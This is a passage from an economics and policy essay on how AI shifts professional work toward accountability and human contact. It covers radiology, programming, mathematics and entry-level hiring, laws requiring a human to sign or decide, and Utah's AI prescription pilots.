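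Travel agents have already experienced something like the predicted change. Online booking took over searching and ticketing, and Silicon Continent reports that employment is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. Yet weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano concludes that automation replaced the weak part of the agents' bundle of tasks and left them with the strong part.

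The rise in average pay doesn't show that any agent got a raise. If six agents earn $40,000 and four earn $60,000, the average is $48,000. If the six lower-paid agents leave, the average rises to $60,000, even though the other four earn the same as before. Garicano does mention that the work itself changed, as the surviving agents moved upmarket and began charging fees for planning.

Travel agents now mostly give advice and sell trips. According to the bureau, they spend most of their time talking with clients, promoting tours and contacting airlines and hotels, and it expects people to keep relying on them to handle problems on a trip. People pay agents mainly for knowing about places and making arrangements, rather than for accountability or consolation, though a family stranded at an airport may well find an agent's voice comforting and will know whom to hold responsible if their hotel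 doesn't exist.

Accountants, Garicano's example of a strong bundle, seem to fit the prediction better. They earn 65% more than bookkeeping clerks, and signing audits may be part of the reason. But accountants also usually have a degree, and many never sign an audit, so the pay gap is weak evidence of what a signature is worth.

In *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) describe AI tools that read invoices, reconcile bank accounts and fill in much of a tax return, leaving the accountant mainly to check and sign the result. They place the statutory audit in a separate group of jobs, where people remain in charge because the law requires it. Their examples are illustrative, and they found no independently audited figures for how much time these tools save.

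Official projections may be a poor guide to future employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. That assumption is hard to defend given AI's progress in 2026. Confident forecasts of automation haven't done well either. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94%.

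### Radiologists and programmers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, predicted that AI would soon end radiology as a profession. Radiology has since received more AI tools than any other part of medicine, accounting for 1,041 of the 1,357 that American regulators had approved by the time of CNN's report. Hospitals are still training more radiologists. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports 1,241 training places in that year's intake, 31 more than the year before, although a slightly smaller share of them filled.

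Radiology is often described as a job with plenty of human work in it. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, summarising an article from 2025, reports that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spend most of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administration. If that is right and machines took over all the reading, the same radiologists would have 56% more time for everything else.

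However, a reader of Understanding AI pointed out that the figure comes from a 2012 study of staff radiologists at hospitals. Many radiologists now work from home and have almost no contact with patients. If machines read the images, these radiologists would have little left to do but sign the reports. Even for hospital staff, the other 64% includes work besides comforting patients. Teaching trainees and advising surgeons take medical knowledge, and a machine could fill in the forms.

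Radiologists still do most of the work of reading scans. According to Slashdot's summary, only 48% of them used AI at all in 2025. CNN attributes the growing demand for radiologists to an ageing population and heavier use of imaging in diagnosis. Their high pay therefore reflects rising demand for technical work that people still mostly do themselves, and is not evidence of what they would earn for taking responsibility for the machine's readings and talking to patients.

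The early signs don't suggest that AI is freeing radiologists to spend more time with people. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) found that some tools will increase the number of images radiologists have to review. In the O-ring model, the doctor chose how to spend the hours the machine saved, but in practice the hospital may choose, and it may want more scans.

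Programmers have handed over much more of their technical work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same team, coding per release would have more than doubled. Something other than writing code was evidently holding most releases back.

The remaining obstacle might be accountability, if senior programmers have to review code before taking responsibility for it. It might also be testing or deciding what to build, or much of the code may have been unnecessary. Downloads didn't rise in line with coding, which fits the last explanation fairly well.

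Human checking also needn't grow as fast as the amount of work done by machines. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a data scientist's AI finds the data, analyses it and drafts a report, and the data scientist checks only the report. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time, a check takes ten minutes, and a failed check means redoing the work it covered. Checking after every step would take about 32 minutes on average. All three steps succeed 86% of the time, so checking only at the end would take about 12 minutes. This saving gives firms a reason to remove human checks wherever they trust the machine enough, even for steps that people would do better.

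### Direct measures of the change in tasks

Job counts and pay can't show how people spend their working time. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) sorted about 19,000 descriptions of American work tasks into 38 types and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each type. They inferred workers' skills from their careers and pay in a long-running survey, then simulated what would happen if AI took over the tasks most exposed to language models, which are largely information processing.

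Office staff who were good at dealing with customers and coordinating colleagues spent more time on that work and earned more. Those who had been good at processing information left for other jobs and lost pay. People from outside gained the most, because they could now do office work without the skill they lacked. Freund and Mann apply the same reasoning to law, where a machine that processes documents would leave lawyers who specialise in them worse off and benefit colleagues who are better with clients.

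This supports the idea that work shifts towards dealing with people, but it is a simulation that holds the price of each occupation's output fixed. It therefore leaves out the possibility that cheap legal work lowers what lawyers can charge. Dealing with customers also includes selling them insurance.

In *The EPOCH of AI*, Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT score tasks by how much they depend on empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. They found that tasks newly added to American job descriptions scored higher than older ones, which also suggests that human abilities are becoming more important at work. But their category of opinion includes judgement and ethics, and a doctor uses judgement both when choosing between two treatments and when deciding whether to stand behind a machine's choice. The scores could be higher because professionals answer for more of what machines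 do, or because they make more difficult choices themselves.

The data are too limited to separate accountability from other judgement. A doctor who spends 90 seconds on a draft report is both looking for mistakes and taking responsibility for the result, and a time-use survey would count this as one activity. A hospital could separate the two by having one doctor check drafts without signing and another sign without checking, but it would have trouble finding doctors willing to sign reports they hadn't checked.

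Gans suggests recording how long people spend on each task before and after a firm adopts AI, how well they do what remains, and which new jobs employers advertise. He warns that researchers can miss the change if they assume occupations keep the same boundaries. A hospital might give one person both the consulting and the supervision of the AI, or split them between a clinician and a technical specialist. If the specialist's job has a new title, a survey of radiologists wouldn't include it.

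New technical work is also the most obvious alternative to the prediction. According to Autor and Thompson, about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that hadn't existed in 1940. Their examples include data scientists, whom American statistical agencies recognised only in 2018, and "forward deployed engineers", recognised only in 2025. In India, Ravindran and colleagues found former sanitation workers who now operate sewer-cleaning robots instead of climbing into manholes. Their new job gives them no more responsibility than before and doesn't involve comforting anyone.

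But new work often goes to different people. Autor and Thompson doubt that radiologists whose diagnostic skill loses its value will become AI researchers. So a profession could shrink to signing off on decisions and consoling people while the technical work moves to another profession.

### Mathematics without blame or comfort

Mathematics is a hard case for the prediction. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI, and was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

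If accountability and consolation were the only work machines left to professionals, pure mathematicians would have almost nothing to do. Nobody has to risk a licence to vouch for a computer-checked proof, because the computer's check is a better guarantee than a mathematician's signature. Few people would sue over a false theorem, and theorems even more rarely leave anyone needing consolation.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. On this view, someone who has a certified proof but doesn't know why it works still has most of the mathematics to do.

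Accountability depends partly on understanding, since nobody can explain and justify a result without it. A doctor who answers a patient's questions about a diagnosis needs to know a fair amount of medicine, even if a machine made the diagnosis. The remaining work of answering for machines may therefore be more technical than the prediction implies. Mathematicians, though, would want to understand a result even if nobody asked them to justify it.

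That doesn't settle whether anyone will pay them for it, and the Fields medallists have a stake in the answer. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. These are fears rather than job losses, but a profession can have very few jobs even if it has a purpose that machines don't fulfil.

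### Fewer jobs for beginners

The young mathematicians' fears fit a wider pattern. Autor and Thompson point out that writing routine code is a minor chore for a senior programmer but the main skill of a junior one. When AI writes this code, the senior has more time for design, and the junior's training loses much of its value. Their framework predicts lower starting pay but possibly more jobs, as people who know what they want to build enter the field without deep technical skills.

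*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses American payroll records up to June 2026. According to veda.ng's summary of the paper's August revision, employment fell mainly where AI replaces tasks, and was flat or rising where AI assists people, especially experienced workers. Firms adjusted more by hiring fewer people than by dismissing staff, and they didn't adjust through base pay. The researchers don't present the pattern as proof that AI was the cause, because it weakens once they account for education and some of the employment gap opened before ChatGPT existed.

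India's top IT firms added a net total of only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year. Ravindran and colleagues interpret this as a sharp drop in demand for entry-level workers. The firms may have hired many people while many others left, but they normally recruit on an enormous scale.

One reason for the mismatch with the framework may be that a firm can give what remains of a junior job to a senior who is already using the AI, instead of hiring a less skilled person to do it. Gans's result about protected bundles shows how rules meant to preserve expert work can lead a firm to make the same choice.

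Suppose a trainee earning $60 an hour spends 40 hours a week doing first readings of scans, and a consultant earning $180 an hour spends 40 hours a week reviewing and signing those readings. Then a machine takes over the first readings. The hospital could let the trainee approve routine scans and send only the difficult ones to the consultant, or a rule could require the consultant to approve every scan.

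| Hours per week | Before the machine | After, trainee may approve routine scans | After, consultant must approve every scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Consultant | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Weekly wages | $9,600 | $3,600 | $7,200 |

The rule keeps the consultant fully employed and leaves the trainee with nothing to do. Dividing the work would halve the hospital's cost, or save somewhat less if the consultant needed extra time to catch up on the cases the trainee handed over. A law that requires a senior person's signature can therefore protect a profession's current members and harm its future ones.

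A hospital that stopped training residents would eventually run out of consultants, because today's trainees are the people who will later sign the reports. Autor and Thompson are fairly optimistic that institutions will find other ways to train people, such as apprenticeships, residencies and simulators. Medicine already has such a system, which may be why the number of radiology training places is still growing while software firms cut back on beginners. Hospitals have reasons to train residents besides the scans they read that week, and most software firms have no similar reasons to train beginners.

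### What comfort and liability pay

Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the United States should gain 847,300 jobs for home health and personal care aides between 2025 and 2035, about one in seven of all the jobs it is expected to add. The main cause is an ageing population, so the growth isn't evidence that people are spending the savings from automation on human company. Aides' wages do show what a large market for such company can pay. The median aide earned $34,900 in 2024, or $16.78 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*.

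Official figures for the same year put the median pay of mental health counsellors at $59,190 and that of registered nurses at $93,600. Counsellors, nurses and aides all comfort people. Nurses probably earn more than aides because of their training and licence more than because they are kinder. Nurse practitioners do a good deal of technical medicine, and the bureau expects theirs to be the fastest-growing occupation of all, up 41% by 2035.

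Care work also pays less than other work requiring similar skills. In *Wages of Virtue* (2002), Paula England, Michelle Budig and Nancy Folbre followed Americans over several years and compared caring jobs with other jobs. Caring jobs paid both men and women less, even after they accounted for education, experience and many features of the job. People who provide human attention usually haven't been able to charge accordingly, though Imas may be right that people value it highly.

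Doctors who kept only the comforting part of their work would have to compete with these occupations. At the $3 a minute assumed earlier, half an hour with a doctor costs $90. Half an hour with a nurse at the median wage costs $22.50, and with an aide $8.39.

There is even less evidence on how much people are paid for bearing liability. Radiologists earn a lot and patients can sue them, but their long training and the limited number of training places could also explain their pay. The pay gap between accountants and bookkeeping clerks is similarly hard to attribute to liability. None of these comparisons shows that people earn more because they answer for the result.

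Professionals who sign off on a machine's work and are personally liable for it should in principle demand extra pay for the risk. If the extra pay only covers the claims they expect to pay, they are no better off. They can earn more than that if they hold a licence that few others have, or if they are unusually good at avoiding losses, but in the second case they are paid for judging the machine's work well rather than for bearing liability.

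A better test would compare auditors who sign with equally experienced colleagues who do the same work but don't sign. Another test could use a change in the law, such as one that let nurse practitioners approve treatments without a doctor. But the nurse practitioners would probably make more of the decisions as well as answer for them, and a rise in their pay could be a reward for either.

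## Laws that require a human to sign, approve or be present

Even if a hospital trusts its machine completely, it may still have to pay a doctor to sign the reports because the law requires it. Such laws are the strongest support for the prediction. But they differ greatly in how much work they require of the person who signs, and employment depends more on that work than on the signature.

Some laws require only a signature. They specify who must sign, and they punish false statements, but they let the signer choose how much to check. Others require a qualified person to supervise by directing the work or watching over the machine, though not necessarily to look at every result. The strictest require a person to consider each case personally and reach their own conclusion.

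Imagine a machine that produces 3,000 results a day, each of which takes a doctor six minutes to read properly:

| What the law requires | What one doctor does in eight hours | Doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| A bare signature | Signs all 3,000 results, at 9.6 seconds each | 1 |
| Supervising the machine | Reads 60 results in full (2%), which takes six hours, and deals with problems for two | 1 |
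| Deciding personally | Reads 80 results in full | 38 |

Laws often combine these requirements, and the penalties don't rise with how much the person does. Some of the heaviest penalties apply to people who sign work they have barely seen.

### Court filings and company accounts

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion filed for a client in an American federal court. The lawyer certifies that the legal arguments aren't frivolous and that the facts have evidence behind them or are likely to. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", but needn't have written any of the document. For a violation, a judge can impose a fine, an order to pay the other side's costs or a non-financial penalty, but no more than is needed to deter a repeat. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility.

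In the best-known AI case, the lawyer who signed the filing hadn't done the research. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a claim against the airline Avianca. He wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court that heard the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca hadn't read the decisions it cited, several of which didn't exist. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, partly because they had stood by the citations after the court questioned them.

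Rule 11 sets no limit on how many documents a lawyer can sign. But a lawyer who signed 500 machine-drafted briefs in a day would struggle to persuade a judge that they had made a reasonable inquiry into one that turned out to be wrong.

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, how much a lawyer must verify an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a sample of the contracts and found them accurate may not need to read the rest. But lawyers must apply their own judgement to advice, and may not leave AI alone to advise clients or negotiate for them. The opinion isn't binding, but state authorities enforce similar rules and can suspend or disbar lawyers who break them.

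The law on company accounts comes closer to requiring only a signature. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and other companies, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful.

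Software already makes thousands of entries a day in a large company's books, and two people are accountable for the books as a whole, though nobody expects the chief executive to check every invoice. This arrangement needs very few people, and it is probably the closest existing model for a professional who takes responsibility for large amounts of work done by machines.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also has a weakness, because its criminal penalties depend on what the officer knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive tried under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The Act is meant to limit this defence by making officers responsible for controls that bring important information to their attention. People who sign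 for a machine would need a similar duty, or they would be safest not knowing about its errors.

### Engineers and auditors

American states require a licensed engineer to seal the plans for many buildings and public works. The seal certifies that the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the design. California defines this as independent control and direction of the work, using initiative, skill and independent judgement. The state's definition adds that the phrase doesn't refer to financial liability. An engineer who seals plans without that control can lose their licence.

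California's rules also require the engineer who signs to be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers about the decisions in the design, such as the choice of materials or method of analysis. The engineer must have made those decisions or reviewed and approved them, no matter who first proposed them. This is close to a legal test of answerability, and an engineer who had only glanced at a machine's drawings would fail it.

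The National Society of Professional Engineers holds the stricter position that an engineer who reviews finished drawings without taking part in the design is not in responsible charge of it. If states enforced that literally, an engineer couldn't seal a design that a machine had produced alone, however carefully they checked it afterwards.

Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers after two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people. One had sealed the drawings, and the other was the project engineer under him. A change to the steel rods that held up the walkways had doubled the load on a connection, and the engineers had not calculated whether it was strong enough. They argued that by custom the steel fabricator designed such connections, but an appeals court upheld the state's decision in 1988.

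Software has almost no comparable requirement for a human to sign or approve work. The American body that sets engineering exams dropped its software exam in 2019 because few people took it. Most programmers can release machine-written code without a licence or a seal, so any accountability they have comes from their employers, their contracts or the ordinary law.

Auditors in the European Union and the United Kingdom must put their names to their work. When a firm audits a company, the EU's Audit Directive requires the individual auditor who carried out the audit on the firm's behalf to sign the report. The firm must also appoint a lead partner who is "actively involved" in the audit. Regulators can fine auditors and bar them from signing reports for up to three years. The Directive doesn't set a required number of hours, so a partner could let machines test every transaction, but reading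 only the final page would probably not count as active involvement.

In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires a "senior statutory auditor" to sign the audit report in their own name on the firm's behalf. The report gives an opinion on whether the accounts present a true and fair view of the company's finances. Knowingly or recklessly including something misleading in it is a crime, punishable by a fine. Parliament wanted the public to know who was answerable, but it left civil liability to existing law, and the Act provides that being named as senior statutory auditor does not add to a person's liability.

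The duty to supervise keeps more people in work when it applies to each project instead of to the machine. One engineer might supervise a machine that designs 3,000 beams a day for the same bridge, but not a machine that designs 3,000 bridges a day.

### Mammograms, prescriptions, insurance and therapy

In the United States, federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram and the report to name that physician. The physician may use a machine as an aid but must still form their own view of the images, so the imaging department described earlier could not run a breast-screening service there by having doctors sign drafts they had barely looked at. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a clinic that breaks the rules or suspend its certificate.

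To stay qualified, the physician must also interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years. If a hospital let machines read the mammograms, and approving a machine's draft didn't count as interpretation, its doctors would lose the right to sign within two years. Unlike laws that require only a signature, this rule protects the skill as well as the task.

Prescriptions need much less personal work. Under federal law, a pharmacist can supply prescription drugs only if a practitioner "licensed by law" has ordered them, and the states decide who qualifies. For controlled drugs such as opioids, the practitioner must also act for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. A secretary may prepare the prescription, but the practitioner signs it and is responsible for it. A doctor who knowingly prescribes opioids without a legitimate purpose can go to prison, and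 one who prescribes any drug carelessly can lose their licence. But no federal rule sets a minimum time for the decision, and for a routine renewal the practitioner might only sign.

A doctor can sign a decision after almost no review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer picked out claims where the treatment didn't match a list of approved uses for the diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. One doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a month. Cigna said the system sped up payments and didn't stop patients from getting care, since it reviewed the claims after treatment.

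California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health plans and insurers from letting an AI system deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The state can fine insurers that break the law, and wilful violations by many health plans are crimes.

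This is plainly a duty to decide personally, which nobody could do in 1.2 seconds. The law doesn't set a minimum time, so a regulator would have to check an insurer's records to enforce it. But 3,000 denials a day under one doctor's name would be hard to explain. An insurer could avoid most of the work by letting its machine approve claims, since the law requires a person only when the decision would go against the patient.

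Illinois goes further and requires a human presence. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. A therapist can use AI for notes and appointments, and can use an AI-drafted treatment plan after reviewing and approving it. But AI may not make therapeutic decisions, try to detect clients' emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

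The Illinois Act comes closest of these laws to reserving consolation for people. It would also require the most workers, because therapists cannot speed up their work much. If each therapist sees eight clients a day for an hour each, 3,000 clients a day would require 375 therapists.

However, the Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A chatbot that comforts a grieving user without calling this therapy may well be exempt too. The Act therefore protects therapists' work more than human comfort in general. Utah's 2025 law is lighter. It limits what mental health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

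### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in every industry. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by law or made with explicit consent. Even then, people can generally ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The maximum fine for a violation is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

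Article 22 does not require anyone to sign a decision. A company that wants its decisions to fall outside the article needs a person to take part in each one, and guidelines from European regulators require that person to have the authority and competence to change the result. A company that relies on an exception needs far fewer people. If 1% of the 3,000 people affected each day contest the decision, one reviewer can reconsider all 30 cases in three hours.

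A German credit case made it harder for companies to avoid EU rules on automated decisions by having a person formally make the decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a low score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people could lose their protection because one company produced the score and another acted on it.

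The SCHUFA judgment comes close to a legal rule against nominal oversight. Under it, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the machine's output determined the result, rather than on whether a person signed it. If a loan officer always follows the score, Article 22 still applies. But the court didn't specify how often the officer must depart from the score, and an accurate score would give the officer few reasons to do so. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

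Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether there is meaningful involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to predict things about someone). Ministers can also define meaningful involvement by regulation. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

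The British Act defines human involvement more strictly than before but requires it less often. Companies can now automate most significant decisions if they tell people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive information such as health data.

The EU's AI Act will add a duty to supervise high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

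Neither article generally requires anyone to approve each result. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can waive this for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate. For most other systems, one trained person with a stop button and enough time to investigate problems could oversee thousands of results a day.

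These duties haven't started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the official standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies need. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards.

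The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay solved little, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the overseer should be or how to enforce the requirement. The first complaint is a little unfair, since Article 26 makes the deployer choose the overseer and sets out what that person needs. But the Act sets no limit on cases per overseer, so a company could easily appoint a well-trained person and then give them far too much to watch.

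### How Utah withdraws a signature

Utah is testing what happens when a state stops requiring a doctor to approve each prescription. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for up to a year, with extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Zach Boyd, who runs the office, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department "draws and redraws" the legal lines between who may do what in medicine "all the time".

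The first such medical agreement, signed in October 2025, lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. It excludes controlled drugs, and the AI can't change a dose or start a new treatment. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) reported that prices start at $4.99 a month.

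| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A doctor checks a sample | 5–10% a month | A weekly sample |

Utah later made Doctronic's first step harder by requiring the AI to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move on, instead of 250 in total. The state's general description of pilots like Nolla's is also stricter than the schedule Nolla published. According to the state, two doctors approve every prescription at first, the AI must agree with them at least 95% of the time to advance, and later checks cover at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

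Most of the saving in doctors' time comes at the last stage, when they review only a sample of prescriptions. If reviewing a prescription takes three minutes, reviewing 1,000 a week takes 50 hours, whether the doctor does it before or after the patient gets the medicine. Reviewing afterwards saves the patient from waiting, but a mistake can reach them before the doctor sees it. Reviewing a 10% sample takes five hours.

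The early stages are also too small to detect rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 suffers serious harm, the chance of seeing no case is 90% among the first 100 patients and 61% among the first 500. Even after Doctronic's 1,250 patients, it is 29%. Agreement with doctors is quicker to measure, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's figure of more than 96%. But measuring agreement can't reveal mistakes that the machine and the doctors both make.

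Acne creams are a sensible place to begin, because few mistakes with them do lasting damage. Nolla's AI treats only adults and uses only treatments from an approved list. It must turn away or refer patients who have severe acne or are pregnant or breastfeeding. If a patient suffers serious harm, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to having doctors review every prescription. The pilot ends in October 2027 unless the state extends it, and officials can cancel it at any time.

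Every prescription carries a doctor's name throughout both pilots, even when no doctor has seen the case. Utah says this guarantees "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged.

The Doctronic contract is hard to reconcile with that. In Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all sides signed despite its title, the state promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a doctor who relies on the AI and is only the "named prescriber". The promise applies as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. Patients can still sue, and the state requires companies to self-insure or buy cover for the AI's mistakes. But this work now carries little risk of losing a licence, a risk that gives a doctor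 with little money a reason to check.

This is fairer to the doctor than making her a moral crumple zone, since she can't control a decision she never sees. But her name then has little purpose except to fit the prescription into pharmacy systems and laws designed for a human prescriber. Nolla's own contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), puts more responsibility on the company by barring its terms of service from excluding liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output.

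Utah can't waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might be a medical device that needs FDA review, and that federal law might allow only licensed humans to prescribe. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't let AI handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. A signature requirement can therefore stop being applied without any legislature repealing it, if one government suspends its rule and another chooses not to enforce its own.

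### Protecting the public or the profession

Utah's Doctronic pilot began in January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, and 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for its suspension in April. The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The board has since set up a working group that reviews new proposals.

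The board had a fair reason to worry about the later stages, when doctors would stop approving each renewal. It also represents a profession that stands to lose the work. But the state office isn't neutral either, because promoting innovation is one of its official aims.

The best argument for licensing is that most clients can't judge an expert's work. A licence guarantees some training, gives the expert a livelihood to lose, and can give an employee grounds to resist an employer. An engineer who could lose their licence for sealing a bad design has a better reason to refuse than one who could lose only their job.

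In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) applies this argument to the people who build AI. Sharma would require engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products, with standardised training and the risk of losing the licence for careless work. Licensed engineers would then be accountable for the design of a scan-reading machine, and one careful decision could prevent the same mistake in thousands of scans. That seems a better use of professional responsibility than asking a doctor to sign each of those scans in a few seconds. But hundreds of people may work on one system, so it would often be hard to say whose licence was at stake.

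There is also good evidence that licensing protects incumbents. Around 2006 North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, began ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. Dentists had complained to the board about these competitors, mostly about their low prices rather than harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board could not claim immunity from competition law, because the state wasn't actively supervising it.

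*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), by Morris Kleiner and colleagues, compares American states that differed in how much nurse practitioners could do without a doctor. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3–16%, but the study found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice insurance premiums. Those are crude measures of quality, since a poor check-up rarely leads to a death or a lawsuit.

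A rule can also harm people who go without treatment because of it. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to mental health care. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic argued that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects and other medicines may check more than the doctor whose signature it replaces. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison when it considers whether the AI should need a patient's existing health record.

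Doctronic stands to gain from that argument, and the early evidence is thin. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so the results couldn't show how safe the AI would be without them.

The details of a rule can help show whom it protects. SB 1120 lets a machine approve a treatment alone and requires a person only to refuse one. If California had mainly wanted to create work for doctors at insurance companies, it would have required them for approvals too. The law helps the doctors who request treatment, and it also helps their patients so far as it prevents wrongful refusals. The Illinois Act is harder to judge. It protects clients from bad advice by machines, but it denies them a cheap service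 that some might prefer to waiting for a therapist, and it lets unlicensed people comfort them in almost the same way.

Laws that require only a signature are the hardest to defend as public protection. They give a court or regulator someone to punish, which may make that person more careful. But a hospital can comply by having one doctor spend 9.6 seconds on each result, and patients may believe they received more attention than that. Requiring the doctor to decide each case personally protects patients better if the doctor catches the machine's mistakes. It also costs 38 times as much in the earlier example, so hospitals and insurers have the most to gain from persuading legislators to drop the rules that would keep the most professionals employed.

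## Who pays and who is blamed when the machine is wrong

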